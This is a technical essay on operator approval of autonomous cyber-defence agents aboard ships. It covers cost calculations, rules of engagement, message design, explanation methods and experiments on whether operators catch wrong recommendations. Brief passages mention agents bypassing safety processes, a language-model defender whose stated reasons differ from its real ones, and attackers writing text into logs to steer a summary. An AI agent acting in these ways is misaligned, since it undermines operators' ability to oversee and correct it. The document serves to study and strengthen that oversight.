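Waiting for approval is also worthwhile because the operator may have information the agent lacks, for example that a technician is working on the controller or that there really is a fire. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* lists bypassing safety processes as a risk of putting AI into control systems. An approval step gives someone a chance to notice such a bypass before it happens.

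### When asking costs less than acting

A simple calculation can compare the two choices. Suppose that the agent wants to isolate a controller, and let:

- p be the probability that the attack is real
- C be the cost of isolating the controller needlessly
- r be the chance that the operator rejects the recommendation when there is no attack
- D be the harm a real attack does while the agent waits for an answer
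- m be the chance that the operator rejects the recommendation when the attack is real
- H be the harm that follows from that mistake.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of needless isolations is (1 − p)C. If it asks, the operator prevents a share r of them, which saves (1 − p)rC. But asking also adds an expected cost of p(D + mH), from the delay and from wrong rejections. Acting alone therefore costs less when

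(1 − p)rC < p(D + mH).

In an invented example, p = 0.8, r = 0.5, D = 10, m = 0.1 and H = 200, so asking adds 0.8 × (10 + 0.1 × 200) = 24. If C is 100, asking saves only 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so the agent should act alone. If C is 500, asking saves 50, so the agent should ask. The two choices are equally good when C is 240. In practice, engineers would have to estimate C, D and H for each machine.

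The result depends heavily on the operator. If r is near zero because the operator accepts everything, approval only adds delay. But a more suspicious operator is not necessarily better. If, with C at 500, the operator rejects 90 per cent of false recommendations but also 40 per cent of true ones, asking saves 90 and adds 72. The net gain is 18, compared with 26 for the less suspicious operator. Designers therefore need to measure both r and m with the people who will be on watch.

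The calculation also leaves out the option of doing nothing, which has an expected loss of about pH, or 160 in this example. If C is 1,000, the expected loss is 200 when the agent acts alone and 124 when it asks, so the isolation is worth recommending only because a person checks it. If that person accepts everything, r and m are both zero, so the expected loss from asking is 208 and doing nothing is the best choice. An inattentive operator may therefore be a reason to remove a very disruptive action from the agent's list, rather than to let the agent take that action alone.

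### When nobody answers

In approval mode, an unanswered request has the same effect as a rejection, so a real attack continues, whereas with a countdown it has the same effect as acceptance. By the time the countdown ends, the harm from waiting has already happened, so the agent should compare only the expected loss from a needless isolation, (1 − p)C, with the expected loss from an uncontained attack, pH. It should go ahead if (1 − p)C is smaller, which with the same figures as before means when C is below 800.

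This gives a different arrangement for each range of C:

| Cost of a needless isolation (C) | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 240 | Act alone and report |
| 240 to 800 | Ask, and act if nobody answers |
| 800 to 1,360 | Ask, and do nothing if nobody answers |
| Above 1,360 | Report the alert without recommending isolation |

When C is above 1,360, even asking the operator is worse than doing nothing, because the operator in this example accepts half of the false recommendations. The boundaries also move if the operator is often away. If nobody is at the console half the time, the operator vetoes half as many false recommendations during a countdown, and also half as many correct ones. The agent should then act alone up to a C of 320.

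A longer countdown gives the operator more time to check, but it also gives the attacker more time. If an extra minute raises r from 0.5 to 0.7 and D from 10 to 20, it adds 8 to the expected loss from the delay. The extra minute also avoids an expected loss of 20 if C is 500, but only 4 if C is 100, so a single countdown for every action would be too short for some and too long for others.

An operator may also fail to respond because of an emergency, when losing another machine would do more harm than usual, or because the attacker has blocked the console and the request never appeared. An attacker who wants the controller out of service could fake an attack and block the console to prevent a veto. The countdown should therefore start only when the console confirms that it has displayed the request. Without that confirmation, the agent should try to reach somebody another way, such as through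 an alarm on the bridge. Meanwhile, it should take only actions that it is allowed to take alone, such as blocking commands to the controller for ten minutes, which may slow the attacker without stopping the machine.

### Open sea and a narrow channel

The level of authority an action needs can depend on where the ship is sailing. Suppose the agent suspects an attack on a ship's steering controller and wants to isolate it. The table keeps p at 0.8, r at 0.5 and m at 0.1, and again uses invented costs.

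| Situation | C | D | H | Saved by asking | Added by asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 50 | 10 | 200 | 5 | 24 | Act alone |
| Narrow channel | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 176 | Ask |
| Narrow channel, crew steering by hand | 100 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 32 | Act alone |

Losing the controller for a few minutes makes a ship drift off its heading in open sea, but may run it aground in a narrow channel. An attacker who controls the steering could also run the ship aground there, so H rises along with C, and the case for asking the operator is weaker than if only C rose. If the operator wrongly rejected 15 per cent of true recommendations instead of 10, acting without approval would be the better choice in the channel too.

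A better response is for the agent to ask the crew to take manual control of the steering before it isolates anything. The procedure by Erstad and colleagues also includes this step for ships in a busy traffic lane. If manual steering bypasses the controller, a needless isolation or a real attack will then do much less harm, so the agent can isolate the controller without an operator's approval.

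Staffing also differs between open sea and narrow channels. In open sea, many merchant ships leave the engine room unattended at night with an engineer on call, so an answer to an approval request may take several minutes. In a narrow channel, somebody is normally in the control room but may be busy. Letting the defence system act without approval is therefore most useful in open sea, where it also does the least harm.

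If nobody answers in the channel, the calculation still favours isolating the controller, because the expected loss from a needless isolation is 400, compared with 1,600 from an uncontained attack. Few captains would accept this, with good reason. When C and H are equal, the agent should act whenever p is above 0.5, so the decision depends on the agent's own estimate of p, and an agent trained only on episodes containing an attack will tend to set p too high. A rule of engagement can forbid the agent from isolating the controller without approval, whatever its estimate, and require it to keep sounding an alarm on the bridge. If the attack is real, the ship could be badly damaged under this rule, so the owner has to accept that risk when writing it.

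The agent also needs a way to determine which rules apply. It could use the ship's position, but an attacker who falsified the position could make the agent apply the open-sea rules while the ship was in a channel. A switch on the bridge with settings for open sea, confined waters and harbour would be harder to tamper with if it had its own wiring. It would also give the crew the certainty about their role that Tate and Cooke ask for.

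### Changing an agent's priorities without retraining

A crew may also want the agent to prefer different actions at different times. In harbour they might care most about protecting data, and at sea about keeping the machinery running. Training a separate agent for every set of priorities takes time. Roke, an ARCD supplier, trained a collection of policies, each striking a different balance between keeping the attacker out and keeping services running. Frazer-Nash describes a follow-on project to choose between them automatically according to the mission and the user's preferences.

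Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, instead adjust a single trained policy while it is running. They used a modified version of CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated network of 16 machines, and trained a PPO agent with a reward that ignored three important servers. They then built a second policy that favours actions protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those servers, whichever the operator chooses. The agent combines the two:

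π = (1 − α) × π(trained) + α × π(priorities)

Here π is the probability of choosing an action, and α sets how much the operator's priorities count. If the trained policy gives restoring the login server a 10 per cent chance and the priorities policy gives it 60 per cent, the combined chance is 35 per cent when α is 0.5.

With α at 1, nearly every action matched the chosen priority, but the agent did worse at its original task. Its performance fell modestly at medium values of α and steeply above about 0.75 when the attacker targeted the three servers. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive version, which keeps α at 0 until the attacker affects one of the relevant servers and then switches it to 1. This version nearly eliminated damage to confidentiality or integrity within 20 steps. It protected availability less reliably, probably because that priority involves all three servers.

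The adaptive version reacts only after a server is damaged, and detects the damage one step late. That would be a serious weakness on a ship, where the damaged machine might be the steering controller. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching in response to earlier signs of an attack. A crew could also change the setting before entering a channel, without waiting for any sign.

Retraining the agent with a bonus for the chosen priority worked well on the 16-machine network, where about 91 per cent of its actions matched the priority. The effect almost disappeared on the largest networks, which had up to 61 machines. The adaptive version matched the priority in about 52 per cent of its actions on every size of network, although its performance on the original task fell more steeply as the networks grew. All of these results came from simulation. The availability measure counted only disruption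 by the attacker, but a ship's crew would care just as much about outages caused by the agent.

After the trained policy and the priorities policy are combined, a separate check has to block forbidden actions and hold back those that need approval. Adjusting the priorities cannot replace these rules of engagement, because it can make an action less likely but cannot rule it out. If the trained policy gives isolating the steering controller a 40 per cent chance and the priorities policy gives it almost none, setting α to 0.5 still leaves a chance of about 20 per cent. Even with α at 1, the formula that Mujtaba and colleagues use gives every action a small probability.

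## Presenting a recommended action to an operator

In the earlier calculation, approval was worth the delay only if the operator rejected many of the false recommendations and few of the true ones. To tell them apart, an engineer needs a message that describes the problem in terms of the machinery. "Contain node 14" means little to an engineer who knows that device as the chilled water pump controller.

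### From alert to recommendation in VIRA

VIRA (Virtual Incident Response Agent) is a "cyber first aid" agent from Exalens. According to Frazer-Nash, its second version splits the work into triage, correlation and action selection. Suppose a console on a ship starts exchanging messages with an unknown computer, which raises an alert. During triage, VIRA decides whether the alert warrants a response. It then looks for other alerts that may belong to the same attack, such as one showing the console scanning the network. Finally, it chooses a containment action, taking into account the effect on the equipment. If VIRA recommends the action instead of triggering it, the recommendation is meant to be worded for a non-expert, but Frazer-Nash gives no example.

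Exalens tested the first version on a ROSbot, a small wheeled robot, connected to sensors, servers and laptops. During a real attack, the intruder set up a hidden channel to control an infected machine. VIRA dismissed an alert about the channel, then blocked only that type of connection between the two machines. When the infected machine began scanning the network, VIRA applied an extended block. When the intruder tried to guess the password for a remote login, VIRA again dismissed an alert before blocking the connection. The researchers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to those of a human defender.

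The robot trial showed that VIRA could choose narrow, low-risk actions on real equipment. But VIRA acted automatically, so the trial did not test whether a non-expert could follow its recommendations. The dismissed alerts would make them harder to follow, because an operator who has just seen VIRA dismiss an alert and is then asked to block the same connection needs to know what changed.

The second version moved to a Dstl drone, chosen partly because such a drone might operate without a cyber specialist nearby. Frazer-Nash built simulators for one drone and for several, using real drone hardware, and recorded network traffic from them for training. Early field trials showed that VIRA could work with the drone's systems to carry out responses, and the team planned a final demonstration for January 2025. In a May 2025 article, Frazer-Nash listed the first aid demonstrator among the programme's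 promising concepts but did not describe the final demonstration or its results.

Exalens also sells a product to manufacturers. Industrial Cyber's *Exalens*, a supplier listing, states that the product tells users whether a cyber-attack, a system fault or a machine failure is affecting operations, and how to respond. An engineer looking at a high temperature reading needs to know which of these is the cause. The listing gives no figures on how often the product is right.

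### What the message has to contain

BMT and its partner Mind Foundry set out to explain why the ship agents chose their actions. According to Frazer-Nash, they found that users first needed to know what had happened, when, where and how. They concluded that explanations have to be timely, suit the reader's role and relate to the operation in progress. An engineer deciding whether to approve a containment action therefore needs at least seven pieces of information.

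| Part of the message | Where the information comes from | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What seems wrong | Detection software and the agent's belief | The operator looks for a worn pump |
| The proposed action | The agent | The operator approves an action on the wrong machine |
| What will stop working | The engineers' analysis of each device | The crew mistake the effects of containment for the attack |
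| How to undo it | The same analysis | A controller stays cut off after the danger has passed |
| How sure the agent is | The agent's belief, corrected using test results | A guess looks like a certainty |
| How long the operator has | Engineers' timings and current readings | The operator answers too late, or rushes needlessly |
| What happens if the operator does nothing | Engineers' analysis and a prediction of the attacker's next move | The operator cannot compare acting with waiting |

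Much of this information is about the ship rather than the agent. For each combination of device and action, engineers can write in advance the text describing which functions would be lost and how to restore them, and check it against the wiring. The software then only has to add current readings and times. This is safer than having a neural network write the whole message, because a mistake about which pump will stop could be worse than no message.

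The agent's confidence is harder to convey. A figure of 70 per cent might mean that the agent has met many similar situations and seven in ten were attacks, or that it has never met anything like this one and its estimate is nearly worthless. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, says that users need to know, among other things, the limits beyond which confidence falls. Another ARCD supplier, Advai, built an agent that recommends actions to a human user and tracks how much it knows about the network. On a simulated network of 35 machines, it earned 22 times the average reward of a PPO agent after limited training. That result concerns its choice of actions, and Frazer-Nash reports no test of whether users understood its uncertainty.

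Predicting what happens if the operator does nothing also involves uncertainty. BAE Systems trained a neural network to predict an attacker's target from the attacker's behaviour. Revell reports that it predicted the targeted user more easily than the exact machine, although it generally identified the right branch of the computer network. If an agent on a ship had similar accuracy, it might only be able to warn that the attacker seems to be heading for the cooling system, without naming a controller.

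The message could also offer alternatives. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Assessing the Consequences of Cyber Mitigation Techniques* (Merz and Morales Rosado, 2023) describes a planned agent for industrial control systems that would rank its recommendations by effectiveness and by how little they disrupt essential operations. The agent might also ask the operator to unplug a component by hand. Development had not started when the paper was published. A ranked list lets the operator choose a less drastic option than rejecting the recommendation outright, but it takes longer to read.

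### Isolating a chilled water controller

Suppose that the agent wants to isolate the PLC that serves a ship's chilled water plant, by blocking all network traffic to it. As before, the pump can keep running without the network. At 02:10, the engineer on watch receives this message:

> ALERT 4471. Tactic: Impair Process Control. Source: multiple. Score: 0.71.
> Recommended response: CONTAIN node 14.
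> ACCEPT / REJECT

A security analyst could make some sense of this, but the engineer has to find out what node 14 is and cannot tell whether containing it will stop the pump. The score of 0.71 could be a probability, a severity rating or the agent's score for the action. The engineer also does not know how soon to answer or what happens if no one answers.

A better version would be:

> Possible cyber-attack on the forward chilled water plant. Please answer by 02:16.
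>
> What seems wrong: since 02:08, two consoles with nobody logged in have sent commands to the plant's controller. The controller has rejected them so far. The pump is running and the water is at 7°C.
>
> Proposed action: disconnect the controller from the ship's network.
>
> What you will lose: readings and controls for this plant on every console. The pump should keep running and hold the water at 7°C. Send someone to watch the gauge at the plant.
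>
> To undo it: press "Reconnect" on this screen, then check that the set value is still 7°C.
>
> How sure: in tests, about 7 in 10 warnings like this were real attacks. Most of the others were maintenance work. Ask the duty technician whether anyone is working on the plant.
>
> If you do nothing: the controller stays connected. An intruder who gets in could stop the pump, and the electronics could overheat about 16 minutes later.
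>
> DISCONNECT THE CONTROLLER / LEAVE IT CONNECTED

The deadline for the engineer's answer depends on how soon the machinery would reach its limit. In the earlier example, the water reaches its 15°C limit 16 minutes after the pump stops. Suppose it takes someone six minutes to reach the plant and start the pump by hand, and the ship's engineers want four minutes in reserve. That leaves 16 − 6 − 4 = 6 minutes for the decision, even if the intruder stops the pump as soon as the message appears. If the water started warmer, at 9°C, it would reach the limit in 12 minutes, and the engineer would have two minutes to answer.

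The message is much longer than the poor one, but most people could read it in about a minute. When the engineer has only two minutes, the console should show the proposed action, the main loss and the deadline first, with the rest underneath.

The "7 in 10" figure should come from tests that include plenty of ordinary days, not from the agent's own estimate. Suppose that in such tests the agent scored 200 recommendations at about 0.7, but only 60 involved real attacks. The message should then show 3 in 10. The suggested call to the technician is useful at either figure.

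Engineers would need a different message if the intruder had raised the set value to 20°C before the agent detected the change. If the agent then disconnected the controller, the controller would keep working towards 20°C, and the crew could no longer correct it from a console. The pump would slow down and the water would pass 15°C with no reading on the screen. The message would then need to include a request for somebody to take manual control of the pump before the agent disconnects anything. It should also include a warning if the ship's other chilled water plant is already out of service.

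An engineer might also ask why the agent does not cut off the two suspicious consoles instead, since that would keep the plant's readings on the other screens. On the simulated ship, however, the attack could continue from a third console. A message offering both options could explain this risk in one sentence, but the risk may not have been the agent's actual reason for preferring to isolate the controller.

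### Whether an explanation reflects the real reason

A trained policy does not store its reasons in words, so another method has to generate an explanation, which may be convincing but wrong. Revell warns that evaluators must judge the quality of an agent's decisions separately from the quality of its explanations. If an agent makes a bad choice, an accurate explanation should help the operator see the mistake, while a convincing but inaccurate one may hide it.

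#### Scores for each piece of evidence

BMT and Mind Foundry used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the agent's inputs. Suppose the agent has a 20 per cent chance of choosing to contain a console when nothing unusual is happening. An alert alone raises this to 60 per cent, a position next to a critical node alone raises it to 30 per cent, and both together raise it to 90 per cent. The alert adds 40 points if counted first and 60 if counted second, so its score is the average, 50. The position adds 10 or 30, so its score is 20. The two scores add up to the full 70-point increase from 20 to 90 per cent.

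These scores come from the agent's own outputs, so they show which evidence affected the choice, but not the agent's goal. Frazer-Nash also notes that common tools of this kind analyse only situations close to the present one, and do not show how inputs work in combination or why behaviour suddenly changes. It tried to fill this gap with genetic algorithms, which worked on simple cases but would need further development to suit methods like PPO or problems where several actions are valid.

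Participants in BMT's evaluation also found the scores hard to use. Although they worked in cyber security, they struggled with negative scores, which mark evidence that made the action less likely, and wanted a higher-level explanation. A ship's engineer would probably find raw scores even harder. Participants relied on the explanation more when they disagreed with the agent, and responded more positively when the evidence matched what they thought should matter. This preference for familiar reasons is also a problem, because an agent that acts on the wrong evidence can lose the operator's approval only if the explanation shows the unfamiliar reason.

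The scores also helped developers look for faults in the agents. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used feature importance in a similar way for a network defender made up of several specialist agents. It added ablation, in which researchers remove something and measure what changes. Ablation tests the cause more directly than a score does, but it is done after training and does not give an operator an explanation during an attack.

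#### A second network that labels behaviour

Cambridge Consultants tried to find the reasons for the agent's actions by examining its neural network. They started with a robotics technique that matches the activity of individual neurons in a controller to the robot's movements. In a cyber defence simulation, they found neurons whose activity followed particular observations, and could partly tell what the agent perceived and how it responded. The technique did not transfer fully from robotics, and later layers of the network discarded information that the agent treated as unimportant.

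The team then added a second network, Juvenal, that uses the agent's internal activity to classify its behaviour, which makes it possible to generate short explanations. In Frazer-Nash's example, the agent updates a machine's access rules because it suspects a denial of service attack, having observed very high traffic on one link. The team made explainability one of the agent's training targets and found no loss of performance. Frazer-Nash gives no figure for how often the explanations were right.

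Juvenal has better access to the real cause of an agent's action than a program that receives only the final action. But it still learns to associate patterns with labels. If every denial of service attack in training came with heavy traffic, it might give heavy traffic as the reason even when the agent responded to something else. It may also give an unfamiliar attack the nearest familiar label.

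Developers could check for this in a simulator by reducing the traffic on the named link, leaving everything else unchanged and running the agent again. If it still updated the access rules, the heavy traffic was not necessary for its decision. They could run the same test on explanations from any other method and report how often changing the stated cause changed the action.

#### Summaries by language models

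Language models write the most readable explanations. In another ARCD project, ADSP proposed a language model that would look up relevant documentation and turn logs and network data into plain summaries. ADSP's earlier GPT-4 defender had a separate module that explained the agent's decisions.

A model that summarises a PPO agent's logs has no direct access to what caused the agent's actions and can only suggest reasons that fit the evidence. When a model chooses the action itself, its stated reason may still differ from what produced the choice, as with the redefined actions in the CAGE Challenge 4 tests. LASR's *Human in the loop*, a British article on AI security in defence, warns that AI-generated explanations can obscure the true rationale or hide flaws, and that users need training to question them.

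Restricting the model to describing the evidence, with a link from each statement to the log entry behind it, is more practical than training users to question explanations. That training will not help an engineer who has six minutes and no way to check the logs. Another program can check that the times, machines and readings in the model's summary match the linked entries. The model should also treat the logs as untrusted, because an attacker may be able to write text into them that changes the summary.

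#### Causal models

A causal model represents how one event leads to another, such as how an intruder on a console could send a command that stops a pump. If the agent uses the model to choose its action, the explanation can come directly from the calculation behind the choice. This gives the closest connection between explanation and decision. The agent can also calculate what it would have done if there had been no intruder on the console. If the model is wrong about the ship, the explanation will accurately report a mistaken reason, which an engineer who knows the plant might recognise.

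Riskaware built a prototype agent of this kind for ARCD. It performed 17 to 40 per cent better than agents without causal knowledge, and intervened more precisely. Camulos spent 18 months on causal models meant for operators and planners to understand, but concluded that the field was still at a very early stage. It found that the approach needed significant advances in scale, and in applications beyond toy problems, before anyone could apply it meaningfully to cyber security.

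Other transparent models have had to give up accuracy. Decision Lab combined logical rules with a neural network to look for malicious insiders in synthetic records of 2,000 employees over 17 months. The explanations and screen design met the project's aims, but the model was poor at identifying the insiders. The team thought improving the model would require more complex processing, which would probably make it harder to explain. Juvenal avoided this trade-off by using a separate network to generate explanations, but this made their link to the agent's reasoning less direct.

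An explanation may also help an attacker. Intellium AI tested whether an intruder could use Shapley values to reconstruct a model's training data and found that this was not possible, but cautioned that other explanation methods might differ. A simpler risk on a ship is that an intruder who has taken over a console can read the recommendation and learn which of their actions the agent has detected. The agent should avoid sending the full message to any console it flags as possibly compromised.

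### A console for different levels of autonomy

The engineer on watch, the person who sets up the agent before the ship sails and anyone who later investigates its decisions all have to understand it. According to Frazer-Nash, Tulpa's console lets users work through simulated scenarios in which they can configure agents and define their policies, monitor their performance, correct their behaviour while they are running, shut them down and review what happened.

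The chief engineer on the ship with the chilled water plant might use such a console to require approval before the agent isolates the controller. During the watch, the engineer would see only requests, recent actions and equipment out of service. Afterwards, a specialist ashore could examine the alerts and the agent's probabilities step by step. BMT and Mind Foundry also provided separate step-by-step and post-mortem views, and Revell notes that the two views need different designs.

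When Frazer-Nash described Tulpa, the project was developing a working prototype and military users were trying out the workflow. By May 2025, Frazer-Nash had reported that the programme had evaluated its prototypes with military users to explore how different levels of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption, but it gave no results. Greater trust is useful only if the agent is reliable, so an evaluation should also record which recommendations users accepted and whether those were right.

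### Whom the crew should call

After the operator approves the isolation, the controller may still be infected, and the crew may not know how to clean it. The Cyber Emergency Response Procedure (CERP) by Erstad and colleagues covers the steps that follow. They developed it with a large offshore operator and a national coastal administration. They first considered writing only checklists, but learned from their discussions that crews could complete a checklist but did not fully understand how to handle a cyber incident as a whole. They therefore made CERP a flowchart that refers to checklists for particular equipment.

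Once the ship is safe, the crew identify the affected system and isolate it or switch to an alternative. They then work through the troubleshooting checklists. If the problem may have spread, they start the procedure again for the next system. When they run out of options, they contact a support team ashore, which may fix the fault remotely, talk the crew through a repair or involve the manufacturer. If this fails, the company arranges repair or replacement. A ship that has lost its electronic charts and has no up-to-date paper ones may have to seek an emergency harbour.

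The Master, or captain, judges whether the ship is safe enough to begin, and the Chief Engineer leads the technical work. In one scenario, the Chief Engineer finds an e-cigarette plugged into a USB port on the engine control panel. All the systems are working, so the Master decides not to isolate anything. The team ashore checks the control system remotely and finds no infection. In another scenario, ransomware appears on a non-essential computer. The Master has a crew member unplug the network cable, and an engineer restores the computer from a backup.

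A recommendation should include a contact as well as a choice of buttons, as the e-cigarette case shows. An agent might recommend isolating the control panel as a precaution when a call ashore could settle the matter without interrupting anything. But if the engineer on watch needs two minutes to reach the Chief Engineer and another two to reach the Master, only two of the six minutes in the chilled water example remain. The owner may therefore have to authorise the engineer on watch to answer alone, in which case the message should list whom to inform afterwards.

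The contact details also have to work during an attack. Erstad and colleagues point out that the connection to shore may be unavailable or compromised, and the agent's own containment could cut it off. A printed card with a satellite phone number would be a simple backup. Erstad and colleagues also recommend training one crew member in cyber incident response, just as ships have dedicated firefighters.

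Erstad and colleagues incorporated suggestions from experienced operators into CERP, but had not yet tested it with crews in workshops or simulated exercises. People in the industry also told them that crews often depart from procedures in real incidents, sometimes with good reason. An exercise could begin with an agent's recommendation and include a case where the crew should reject it and call the technician.

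## Checking whether operators catch wrong recommendations

When an engineer approves a containment action, the agent's log looks the same whether the engineer checked the recommendation or simply trusted it. Designers can tell the difference by giving operators some wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many they accept.

### Why operators miss mistakes

| Effect | What happens | Example on watch | How a test can detect it |
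|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator gives the agent's advice more weight than other evidence | Approves isolating a controller although a technician has just reported working on it | Compare decisions on the same evidence with and without the advice |
| Complacency | The operator stops monitoring because the automation usually works | Does not look at the water temperature after an automatic isolation | Record which readings the operator checks |
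| Alarm fatigue | The operator stops paying attention because so many alarms are false or trivial | Presses a button just to clear the message | Compare quiet watches with busy ones |
| Loss of skill | The operator tries to check or take over but is out of practice | Cannot run the pump from the local panel | Repeat the same task after several months |

Complacency and alarm fatigue can look alike, because in both cases the operator is not really checking. Complacency comes from trusting the system too much and alarm fatigue from trusting it too little, so designers who cut false alerts reduce alarm fatigue but may encourage complacency.

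Lack of knowledge is a separate problem from loss of skill. An engineer who never learned to interpret network traffic will not learn to do so by practising with pumps.

### Experiments with wrong security advice

Several recent experiments tested how people respond to AI advice on security. They used laptops, drone data and office software, so they are only indirect evidence of how operators in a ship's control room would respond.

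*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 Windows users, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and deliberately bad advice on the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four letters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

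The researchers classified participants as distrusting the chatbot in 17 of 28 cases of bad advice, but some followed it anyway. One participant with no experience of firewalls carried out the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Participants could not look anything up elsewhere, and an engineer alone on watch may be in a similar position. Evaluators therefore need to count the recommendations operators approve, not just ask whether they trust the agent.

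In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people 20 intrusion alerts from drones to check. The detection software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six, and its stated confidence did not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. One group saw only the software's verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence. Participants gave one answer before using their interface and another afterwards.

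| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the right answer when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept the right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent, so participants who were given explanations did little better than the software alone. The explanations helped them correct their own mistakes, but also led them to abandon correct answers. The last row matters most for approving containment, because it covers the cases where the operator is the only protection against the software's mistake. Its figures are rough, since each person saw at most six wrong verdicts. All the participants had some experience of AI, and they reviewed past incidents without having to run machinery as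 well.

In *ContextBuddy* (2025), 13 people classified alerts, and 12 of them had never used an intrusion detection system. They got 65 per cent right when they had all the data, and 87 per cent when AI software selected the relevant data for them. They did worst on false alarms, which would lead a defensive agent to contain healthy equipment. Each person saw one false alarm in each part of the experiment. Nobody classified it correctly with all the data, but seven of the 13 did with the software's selection. When participants could switch between the selection and the full data, nobody got it right. That part always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

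The experiment closest to an approval button is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty volunteers approved or refused 960 requests from an office software agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which seems harmless, but it has already copied the raw invoices into that file. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the request.

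| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising it this way cut wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

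Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. The summaries they saw were accurate, but when Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that has to find the consequences, it missed about 11 per cent of violations. Bad requests may also be rarer on a ship than in this experiment, and people who seldom see one are likely to be less watchful.

### The Intelligent Ship trials

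Dstl's Intelligent Ship project put experienced naval officers in a simulated warship with AI tools for navigation, air defence, machinery and damage control. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes four evaluation events in which Royal Navy advisers played roles such as commanding officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. At the final event, the officers ran five simulated episodes. The tools worked separately in some episodes and passed information directly to one another in others. The officers then filled in questionnaires on their workload, awareness of the situation and trust in the system.

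Tate, Purvis and colleagues report in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that the officers felt less rushed when the tools were linked, particularly during air defence and damage control. But they tended to trust the linked system less, and they rated their awareness lower during planning and transit. The linked episodes came first, so the officers may have been more aware in the later ones because they had more practice. There were too few officers for firm conclusions, and Cooke and Tate describe the results as only indicative.

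If linked tools do lower operators' awareness, operator approval would be a weaker check on wrong recommendations. An engineer who has lost track of which pumps are running cannot judge whether the ship can spare another. During the first two events, the officers were already checking by voice that the system was doing its tasks, because many automated processes gave little confirmation.

The project also tried different levels of authority with Rolls-Royce's Artificial Chief Engineer, which manages a ship's power and propulsion. Mansor reports in *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* that when the system acted alone and told users what it had done, they found its decisions mostly logical and its screen clear. When they had to approve or veto its decisions, they found the screen hard to interpret quickly and said it gave too little information, although only two buttons had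 been added to it. There were too few users for a statistical test, but the result suggests that adding buttons to an automatic system's screen may not be enough to turn it into an approval system.

The trials did not measure how often officers caught wrong advice. None of the tools was a cyber defence agent, and the simulation only partly imitated a platform management system. The episodes were also short, averaging about 15 minutes according to Mansor, so they could not show how well people check recommendations after hours with little to do. The trials do show that a naval laboratory can bring together real officers, AI tools and a ship scenario, which is most of what a proper test needs.

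### What an engineer can judge

A recommendation to isolate a controller is sound only if an attack is under way, isolation will stop it, and the ship can manage without the controller. An engineer with no security training can do little to check the first two conditions, because the evidence is in network traffic that the agent has already interpreted. If the agent has mistaken maintenance for an intrusion, its message will describe an intrusion. Critics of requiring the engineer's approval can therefore argue that it adds a delay and makes the engineer responsible for the agent's mistake, without making the mistake less likely.

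A good explanation does not ensure that operators catch a wrong recommendation. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a tool that explains alerts from intrusion detection software. In one test, the software flagged unusual but harmless events, such as a maintenance process departing from its normal behaviour. The tool correctly reported what had triggered these false alerts, and so gave a reason to believe them.

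However, an engineer may know about the maintenance, or that the other pump has been taken apart, that the ship enters a narrow channel in ten minutes, or that a sensor has been giving odd readings all week. Many recommendations are wrong for reasons like these, and an engineer can reject them without understanding the network evidence.

Research on other kinds of AI advice gives this reply some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used specialists on tasks that suited their expertise. Of the nine that did, five used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three others had specialists doing realistic work, but their evidence of the bias was much weaker. An engineer judging the effect of losing a pump is in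 the specialists' position, but when judging a network alert, the same engineer may know no more than the online workers did, despite having more at stake.

Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An engineer may likewise reject a correct warning because the temperature is steady and the pump is healthy, even though an intruder can take over a controller some time before interfering with the machine.

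An engineer's approval is therefore a reasonable check on the consequences of an action but a weak check on the diagnosis. Some mistakes the engineer misses will do little harm, since isolating a healthy controller matters less if the ship can spare it. Isolating the wrong device during a real attack is more serious, because the ship loses a working device while the attack continues, and the engineer may believe the danger is over. Somebody or something else has to check the diagnosis, and a test has to measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

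### A test with deliberate mistakes

A test could run as follows:

1. Recruit engineers who will actually stand the watch, and give them only the training they would receive on board.
2. Run full-length watches in a simulator, using the ship's real console design and approval messages. Include routine adjustments, phone calls and machinery alarms at the rate in the ship's own records.
3. Insert correct and wrong recommendations at unpredictable times, and include watches with no recommendation at all.
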